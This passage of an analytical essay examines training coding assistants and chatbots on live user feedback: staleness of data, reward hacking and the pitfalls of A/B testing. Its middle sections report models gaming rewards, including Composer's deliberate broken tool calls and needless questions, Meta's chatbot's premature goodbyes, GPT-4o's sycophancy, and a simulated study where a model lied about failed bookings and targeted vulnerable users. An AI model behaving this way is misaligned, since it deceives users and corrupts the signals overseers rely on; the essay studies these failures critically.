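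Counting updates is also a crude measure, because 256 small updates may change a model less than 16 large ones. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) relates collapse to both staleness and the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) over the whole run. A run may therefore look stable only because it ended early, which matters for a product that keeps training for months.

Reusing a batch for many updates can also reduce accuracy. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), increasing the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy after 1,600 steps for all three algorithms tested, including GSPO. However, 80% to 95% of the tokens passed the paper's test for being effectively on-policy, so accuracy can fall even when average agreement between the policies is high.

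*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that training can collapse when a token has a negative advantage and the current policy has already made it much less likely. The destabilizing updates come from the text after such a token. If this also happens with live feedback, the risk could be particularly high in editors, where users reject most suggestions.

Small amounts of staleness seem to do little harm. In AReaL, Fu and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 4 updates for code and 8 for mathematics. The system trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems and was at least as accurate. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses unmodified GRPO because its lag stays small. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that allowing more lag slowed Qwen3-8B's learning in the first 400 steps.

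*DORA* (2026) shows that comparisons of fresh and old answers can mislead when the problems differ in difficulty. With an age limit of three updates, fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%, but the difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems led to longer answers, which were more likely to be unfinished when an update arrived and so to count as old. These figures don't directly measure how well a model learns from the answers.

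The same confounding would occur in a product. Harder tasks take an agent longer to complete and users longer to judge, so a company that discards records older than a certain age would remove difficult tasks and slow reviewers from the training data.

Nearly all these experiments use mathematics or code with automatically checked answers. A checker would score the same answer the same way three weeks later, but a user might not make the same decision. If Tab makes one update per deployment, 256 updates take 16 to 21 days. During that time developers may start new projects or change their habits, and token ratios don't correct for either.

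### Correcting old data or deploying a new checkpoint

Cursor chose to collect new data instead of correcting old data. Jain reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which allows 12 to 16 checkpoints a day. Composer's five-hour cycle allows four or five.

Jackson and colleagues say this keeps Composer's data fully or almost fully on-policy. They expect off-policy training to make a noisy objective harder to optimize and to increase the risk of over-optimization, where training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, developers may welcome explanatory comments when one suggestion in five has them. Training repeatedly on a log of those suggestions could lead the model to add comments everywhere. Importance weights can't show that users would tire of this, because nobody in the log saw comments everywhere, but the next deployment would show it within hours.

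When Cursor trains Composer on simulated tasks, without users, its main strategy is also to limit how off-policy the samples become. After each training step, it sends the generating machines only the changes to the weights, which compress to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The machines can load these changes in the middle of a task. However, neither of Cursor's posts on live training reports an experiment comparing redeployment with corrected training on older data.

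The argument for correction is strongest for small products. Tab receives at least 25 million requests in 1.5 hours. A product with 100,000 requests a day would need more than eight months to collect as many. It could train on much smaller batches, but the updates would be noisier. Reusing several weeks of records with truncated weights makes better use of the data. For ten-token completions, the first table suggests that the log keeps 90% of its effective size even with typical token differences of 10%.

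Personal agents have the least data. OpenClaw-RL uses PPO clipping in addition to its limit on the effect of hints. Wang and colleagues send new weights to the serving software only at defined points, so a user always deals with one consistent version.

Slow feedback also weakens the case for constant redeployment, because users may respond after the checkpoint that produced the work has been replaced. Slow feedback usually comes from agents doing long tasks, whose outputs have too many tokens for exact importance weights to be practical. The realistic options for these agents are accepting the known bias of per-token corrections, rewarding each step separately, or releasing checkpoints less often so that users have time to respond.

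Frequent releases also have risks. If the tests before release miss a serious fault in one checkpoint out of a hundred, a faulty version would reach users about every three weeks at Composer's pace and about once a week at Tab's. The next checkpoint may fix the fault quickly, but users still have to work with a tool whose behaviour can change several times a day. A company that releases monthly can test each version more thoroughly and watch it for longer.

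The two approaches can also be combined. In the earlier calculation, a fifth of Composer's responses arrive after the next checkpoint has gone live. Those records are only one release old, so Cursor could use them with a truncated ratio instead of throwing them away.

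## How models exploit the signal

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In live training, a model can exploit the data pipeline so that its failures never reach the training code. It can also exploit a reward that leaves out something users care about, or influence the users who supply the feedback. The model doesn't need to plan any of this, because sampling produces varied behaviour and training reinforces whatever scores well.

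### Two exploits in Composer

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two exploits that arose during Composer's live training. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for making one. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

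Examples with broken calls were discarded and added nothing to the gradient, so training never directly reinforced those calls. But genuine attempts at hard tasks mostly failed and earned negative rewards, so training made such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all options add up to 1, this made the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

The other exploit arose because part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, so it asked more questions and made fewer edits.

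The table shows why both exploits increased the model's reward. Cursor hasn't published its reward values, so the table uses invented values of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Cursor fixed the first exploit by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. For the second, Cursor says only that it modified the reward, so the table uses an assumed penalty of 0.4 for each question. Bold marks the option with the higher reward.

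| Situation | Option | Expected reward before the fix | Expected reward after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a 20% chance of success | Try it | −0.6 | **−0.6** |
| | Make a broken tool call | **0** | −1 |
| Clear request, 40% chance of a good edit | Edit | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| | Ask a question | **0** | −0.4 |
| Ambiguous request, 15% chance of a good edit | Edit | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| | Ask a question | **0** | **−0.4** |

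After the fix, asking is still the better choice when the request is ambiguous. Cursor wants Composer to ask then, and so do many developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

With the invented rewards, an edit is always worth making if it is more likely than not to succeed, so the fall in editing would have stopped by itself. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward that they don't describe. A reward could have this effect if it compared each edit with the average edit but gave every question 0. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of request, for which edits succeed 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. The average is 60%, so Composer would learn to ask questions instead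 of making the two weakest kinds of edit. The remaining edits would then average 80%, which puts the 70% edits below average too. Composer would end up editing for only a quarter of requests.

Gaps in the reward also appear in training without live users. GitHub's early completion model padded its code with comments, as described earlier. When Cursor trained Composer 2 on simulated tasks, the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's engineers watch for such habits and occasionally add a reward to correct one.

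### More hearts, less help

Training can also raise the reward by changing how users feel about the answers. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love], the predictor of heart reactions. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In the randomized test on live users, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
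|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts per message | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained for hearts, and both ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one version and 1,280 in the other. The intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user may send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

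The premature goodbyes came from the version with the highest weight, which used phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. Because "bye" only doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages by 2.1 percentage points would produce about 2% more hearts.

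Most of the increase in hearts probably came from a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual company. Real users did respond to the change, so the predictor was at least partly right about them. But the test doesn't show that the warmer answers benefited them, and the lower helpfulness scores suggest that some answers were worse.

Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief.

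Adding a reward also dilutes the others. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, helpfulness accounts for 0.7 / 1.3 = 54% of the total weight instead of 70%, even though its own weight is still 0.7. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. The model could then still say goodbye at the natural end of a conversation, but would gain nothing by doing so in the middle.

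### Thumbs-up and flattery

OpenAI believes a similar dilution contributed to its best-known failure of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28.

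According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

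Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so their response didn't expose the problem. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched it. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one.

Later studies disagree about how far people's preferences cause sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two answers, they preferred the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. People often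 favoured agreement most when the user was right.

When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but −2 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people using a chatbot, so they resemble live feedback more closely than the annotators' judgments in Community Alignment do. This suggests that live training could reward models for agreeing with such claims, although the conversations in the two datasets also differed, which may partly explain the result.

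*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned from fixed datasets, not from repeated rounds of reactions to their own answers.

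Even a weak average preference for flattery can have a strong effect on training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Meta's method learns from the highest-scoring of four answers, so traits common among top-scoring answers influence it more than people's average preferences do.

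### Manipulating simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, a simulation produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on those ratings.

In one setting, users asked the model to make a travel booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

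In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else appropriately. This fits the earlier result that the best policy chooses separately in each context. If the context reveals who belongs to a small group, the policy can exploit that group without losing reward from the others.

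The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it made the model look safer on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour and tested no real ones, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. But newer models do react to information about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented user profiles, placing the matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. False reports of success also occur in practice.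 In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken, though the survey can't show whether training on feedback caused this.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving because they want their work done. Developers can therefore treat each exploit as a bug report.

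Some cheats work only in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model rebuilds a feature deleted from working code. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and output. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code to recover, so this trick would not work in live training.

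But Cursor used automated monitoring tools to discover that cheating, so it wasn't invisible in simulation. Monitoring also caught Composer's excessive questions. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken tool calls. So neither live exploit is a documented case of users exposing a cheat, and both developed while real users were supplying the feedback. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and that assumption fails when a model exploits a gap in the reward.

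GPT-4o's sycophancy supports the argument only in part. Users in the small test missed the problem, but OpenAI recognized it within days of the full release, from early usage and internal signals that included user feedback. Whether feedback can reveal a failure depends largely on what users notice before they respond:

| Failure | When users can notice it | Likely feedback before then |
|---|---|---|
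| Needless question | Immediately | – |
| False report of success | When they check the result | Positive |
| Flattery | Immediately for some, never for others | Positive |
| Code that is hard to maintain | Weeks or months later | Accept |
| Security flaw | After an audit or attack, if ever | Accept |

Even an immediately visible failure goes unpunished if the reward ignores the user's reaction, as Composer's questions showed.

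Security flaws are a particular problem because insecure code often works. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote for its benchmark contained exploitable vulnerabilities. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), agents recognized the risk but still delivered insecure code in 90 of 434 runs that triggered a vulnerability. Training on accepts could easily favour such flaws, though neither result shows that it caused them. If developers accept a secure version 40% of the time and a shorter, insecure one 45% of the time, the reward favours the insecure one.

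Users may also accept flaws they know about. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, found that people who build software mainly by prompting do this to get code faster. Their accepts accurately reflect what they want now, but don't account for the work of repairing the code later.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the AI's flattery, objected to it, and stopped conversing with the AI, using it only for practical tasks. The remaining feedback on conversations therefore comes disproportionately from people who like the flattery or haven't noticed it.

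### Users who check less

Feedback can also change because users behave differently, even if the model's work stays the same. Suppose users check 80% of an agent's edits, reject every bad edit they check and accept everything else. A bad edit then has a 20% chance of being accepted. With the 25% threshold from earlier, its expected reward is −0.05, so training favours making no edit over making a bad one. If users check only 70% of edits, the chance rises to 30% and the expected reward to +0.05, so training favours making a bad edit over making none.

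The largest study of such a change, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) over seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

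Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved. Better code also needs fewer comments, so the fall in comments fits both explanations. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this may only mean that requests waited longer in the queue.

An experiment with a known right answer gives clearer evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Each session included one obviously dangerous command in place of a real permission request. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with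 an automated check.

In the same company's usage data, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Still, a decision about a plan probably gives a training system more information than another approved command.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't always check agents' other actions as carefully. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). Part of the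 difference may arise because heavy users hear about more problems, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they don't show whether anyone's habits had changed.

Other studies find that developers still do a lot of checking. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and found that their work had shifted modestly from writing code towards verifying it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a common "trust but verify" pattern, in which developers treat suggestions as drafts. But developers were also more likely to accept suggestions on very familiar or very unfamiliar tasks. They may be least able to recognize a mistake on the unfamiliar ones.

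Many users eventually stop making individual decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing an Anthropic study, that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. A training log that counted each automatically approved action as an accept would contain positive judgments that nobody had made.

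## Measuring whether the training helped

Reward can rise without the new checkpoint being more useful, because the model may have found an exploit or users may have begun to check its output less. Companies usually test for usefulness with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the old checkpoint and others to the new one over the same days, then compare how the two groups behave. Random assignment balances out differences in habits, projects and working hours on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from something the company changed.

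An A/B test measures the effect of everything that differs between the groups, so an improvement may not come from the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports two tests of one checkpoint against the same production system. When Microsoft's engineers changed only the model, dismissed suggestions per user rose by 12.2%. When they also changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, dismissals fell by 10.1%.

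A change can also be real without being statistically significant. Microsoft found no significant rise in dismissals for an earlier model, but its estimate was +16%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +35%.

### Randomising by user or by request

Most online experiments assign each user to one version, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). Some assign each request separately, for instance when the company can't track users. Others assign all of a customer's users together, because everyone under one contract must have the same features.

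Randomising by request gives more data points, but it can produce the wrong answer when one suggestion affects the next. In the earlier example, users accept an intrusive suggestion 30% of the time and a restrained one 25% of the time, but each intrusive suggestion lowers the chance of acceptance for each of the next ten suggestions by one percentage point. Suppose one checkpoint makes only intrusive suggestions and the other only restrained ones.

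| Randomised by | Accept rate, intrusive | Accept rate, restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 25% | 20% |
| User | 20% | 25% |

If the company randomises by request, about five of any user's last ten suggestions were intrusive, which lowers both checkpoints' accept rates by five points. The restrained checkpoint appears to be worse because its accept rate includes half of the drop caused by the other. Randomising by user limits the drop to the intrusive checkpoint's accept rate. Statisticians call this influence of earlier suggestions on later decisions a carryover effect, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) shows how to correct for it if its duration is known.

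JetBrains found evidence that completions affect one another. Its model for deciding when to request a completion blocked about 20% of the requests it handled, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. de Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users changing how they worked, which created more opportunities for completions. The two figures imply about 8% more opportunities (0.862 / 0.80 = 1.08). GitHub says its 2025 tests of next edit models covered a small percentage of requests, so it is unclear whether it assigned users or individual requests.

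When a test assigns whole users to groups, the analysis also has to account for the correlation between each user's prompts. With *m* prompts per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Han and colleagues treated prompts as independent, and their smaller gain, a 9.7% rise in hearts, was only just significant. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough to make it non-significant. JetBrains avoids this problem by resampling whole users to estimate the uncertainty.

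### Comparing training methods

Comparing two ways of training is harder than comparing two finished checkpoints. Suppose Cursor tested a new reward formula by letting two versions of Tab learn from users for a month. If both trained on everyone's decisions, each would learn partly from decisions about the other's suggestions. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias and find it in a large test of a global recommender system. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most web platforms' tests of such models violate the assumption that one group's treatment does not affect the other group's outcomes.

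*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that training each version only on its own users' decisions slows learning, especially for a version with a small share of the users.

### Novelty

People may use a feature more because it is new, then lose interest. This novelty effect makes a short test overestimate the lasting benefit. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) contrasts it with the primacy effect, in which the benefit grows as users get used to the change.

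A measured difference that shrinks steadily from day to day is one sign of a novelty effect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that a test starting on a weekend can show the same pattern. Comparing newcomers with people who have had the feature for a while shows the size of the novelty effect. The daily figures don't, because they combine the two groups.

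Microsoft's tests ran for 5 to 14 days, which is too short to detect the kind of habituation researchers observed in code reviewers over seven months. Cursor replaces a Tab checkpoint after about two hours, so a test limited to that period would reveal even less. Cursor could instead keep a random share of users on a fixed checkpoint for several months and compare them with everyone else. This would measure the effect of the whole training loop, including any slow change in users' behaviour.

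### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose a company tests 24 candidate models that are all as good as the current one, and measures each one's effect on dismissals with a standard error of 5%. On average, the best-looking candidate will appear to cut dismissals by almost 10%. This is the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025) explains that extreme estimates are more likely to be selected, even when noise produced them.

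*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this error from the loss from choosing the wrong candidate. In the example, the company loses nothing by launching the apparent winner, since all the candidates are equal, but it believes in an improvement that doesn't exist. Testing the winner again on new users would give an estimate without this bias.

Microsoft tested 24 candidates, and the effects it reports for the released models come from the same tests it used to select them. The standard error for dismissals in the final test was about 5%. The engineers considered many metrics and tried the models themselves, so the bias from this selection is probably smaller than in the example.

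Testing many metrics causes a similar problem. Microsoft reported 12, and if these were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. After a correction for the 12 metrics, the final model's lower latency is still significant, but its 10.1% fall in dismissals isn't.

Good metrics don't guarantee a good model. In one early round, two candidate models met all of Microsoft's numerical criteria, including those from the A/B tests, but people who tried them found that they made suggestions too often, misplaced insertions and duplicated code.

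### Accept rate and shown rate together

A company that picks candidate models by accept rate alone will favour those that rarely make a suggestion. The number of accepted suggestions per opportunity is the shown rate multiplied by the accept rate, so relative changes in the two rates can also be multiplied. The next table extends the earlier calculation for Cursor's Tab to every release with figures for both rates, assuming that the figures are relative changes and refer to the same traffic.

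| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |
| Snowflake SQL completion, 2026 | +20% | +48% | +78% |

Three of the five releases have much higher accept rates but hardly change the number of accepted suggestions, so their benefit is fewer interruptions. GitHub also publishes how often users hid a suggestion. If that rate is per suggestion shown, the number of hidden suggestions fell by 35% in May and 44% in November.

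Interrupting users less often can save them a lot of time. With the timings used earlier, an accept saves 6 seconds and a reject wastes 2. If the old Tab had an accept rate of 25%, then 1,000 suggestions led to 250 accepts and 750 rejects, which saved no time overall. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, with 253 accepts and 537 rejects, and save about 440 seconds. All but 17 of those seconds come from fewer rejects. On the same assumptions, GitHub's November release saves about 400 seconds even though users accept fewer suggestions.

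GitHub's April release gave users more help, with 30% more accepted suggestions and about 3% fewer hidden ones. Snowflake's model also gave more help, but interrupted users slightly more often. For every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, users accepted 178 and passed over 822. The new model made 1,200 suggestions, of which users accepted 316 and passed over 884, 7.5% more than they passed over with the old model.

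The Snowflake figures are also the least certain, because Snowflake compared two seven-day periods instead of assigning users at random. If traffic was 20% higher in the second period, accepted suggestions per opportunity rose by only 48%. The new model's median latency was also 71% lower, and users may have accepted more suggestions partly because they appeared sooner. GitHub's figures come from A/B tests against the production model. Jain doesn't say how Cursor compared the two Tab models or whether the 21% is per user or per request. If it is per request and users made 5% more requests with the quieter model, accepted suggestions per user rose by 6% instead of 1%.

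Only Cursor's model learned from users' live decisions. GitHub's next edit models learned from recorded editing sessions and later also from a reasoning model that graded their suggestions, though GitHub doesn't specify which release introduced the grader. Snowflake used employees' edits and a language model as a judge. The table therefore doesn't show how well live training works in general, and its largest gain came from a system that didn't use live training.

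Counting accepted suggestions also ignores their length. Cognition reports 54% more characters per suggestion from a Windsurf model while keeping the accept rate and frequency of suggestions constant. The calculation in the table would show no improvement for that model.

### Composer's results

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 after live training. Agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Improvement on all three is encouraging because an exploit that improves one measure will often worsen another.

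The post doesn't give uncertainty intervals, the number of users, the length of the test or how long an edit must survive to count. Noise may not be the main concern. If 80% of edits persisted before and the increase is relative, about 3,800 independent edits per group would make the increase two standard errors. Edits by the same user aren't independent, so the test would need more, but Cursor probably has enough traffic to supply them.

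More importantly, the post doesn't report how many edits each version made in the test. If 2.28% is the change in the share of edits that persist, Composer could have achieved it by avoiding risky edits, as it did when it learned to ask needless questions instead. Readers need the number of edits to interpret the persistence rate, just as they need the shown rate to interpret the accept rate. Lower latency may also have reduced complaints by itself.

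Even a precisely measured improvement wouldn't show that live feedback caused it, because almost any sensible extra training might have helped. To isolate the effect of live feedback, Cursor would need to give a third group of users a checkpoint trained for equally long on simulated tasks, or on the same contexts with rewards from a grader instead of users. Cursor has published no such comparison for Composer or Tab.

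### Predicting the result before release

A/B tests are slow and expose users to bad candidates, so companies try to predict their results. As described earlier, the scores from Meta's predictor of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with live results across ten chatbot versions. Ten is a small sample, but treating the versions as independent still gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99.

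Microsoft had less success with Copilot. In its most promising benchmark, a language model predicts whether users would accept or reject a candidate's suggestions in recorded situations. It is given users' decisions on earlier suggestions in the same situations. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted accepts to predicted rejects tended to get fewer dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase of development and −0.45 in the second. But each phase had at most ten tests, and the 95% interval for the second phase's correlation was −0.92 to +0.34. None of the correlations Microsoft highlights was significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

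Another benchmark's score correlated more strongly with dismissals (0.84 in the first phase) than with accepts (0.25). The benchmark may have mainly measured how often a model made suggestions.

The contrast with Meta may be partly because Microsoft ran live tests mostly on candidates that had already done well offline, which leaves less variation for a benchmark to explain. Meta's predictor was also trained on the same kind of reaction it was predicting.

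Cursor tests its agents offline on a suite built from its own engineers' sessions. Naman Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026) that the suite's rankings match live results better than public benchmarks do, but gives no correlation. Live experiments still catch agent versions whose output looks correct to a grader but is worse to work with.

A predictor becomes less reliable once a model has trained on it, and none of Meta's ten versions had trained on its predictor. During training, Meta's policy learned from the highest-scoring of four answers. An answer can score highest because users would like it or because the predictor overrates it, so the winner's curse applies here too. Suppose the answers' true appeal and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of four answers is then expected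 to score 1.46 above average, but half of that is the predictor's error, and the answer's true appeal is only 0.73 above average.

Further training can increase that share if the policy starts producing more of something the predictor consistently overrates, such as farewells. In Meta's live test, the predictor correctly predicted that the two versions trained on it would get more hearts, but two versions are too few to show how accurate its scores remained. Checking the trained policy with a second predictor helps only if that predictor makes different mistakes. If both were trained on the same log, both probably learned that messages containing "bye" get more hearts.
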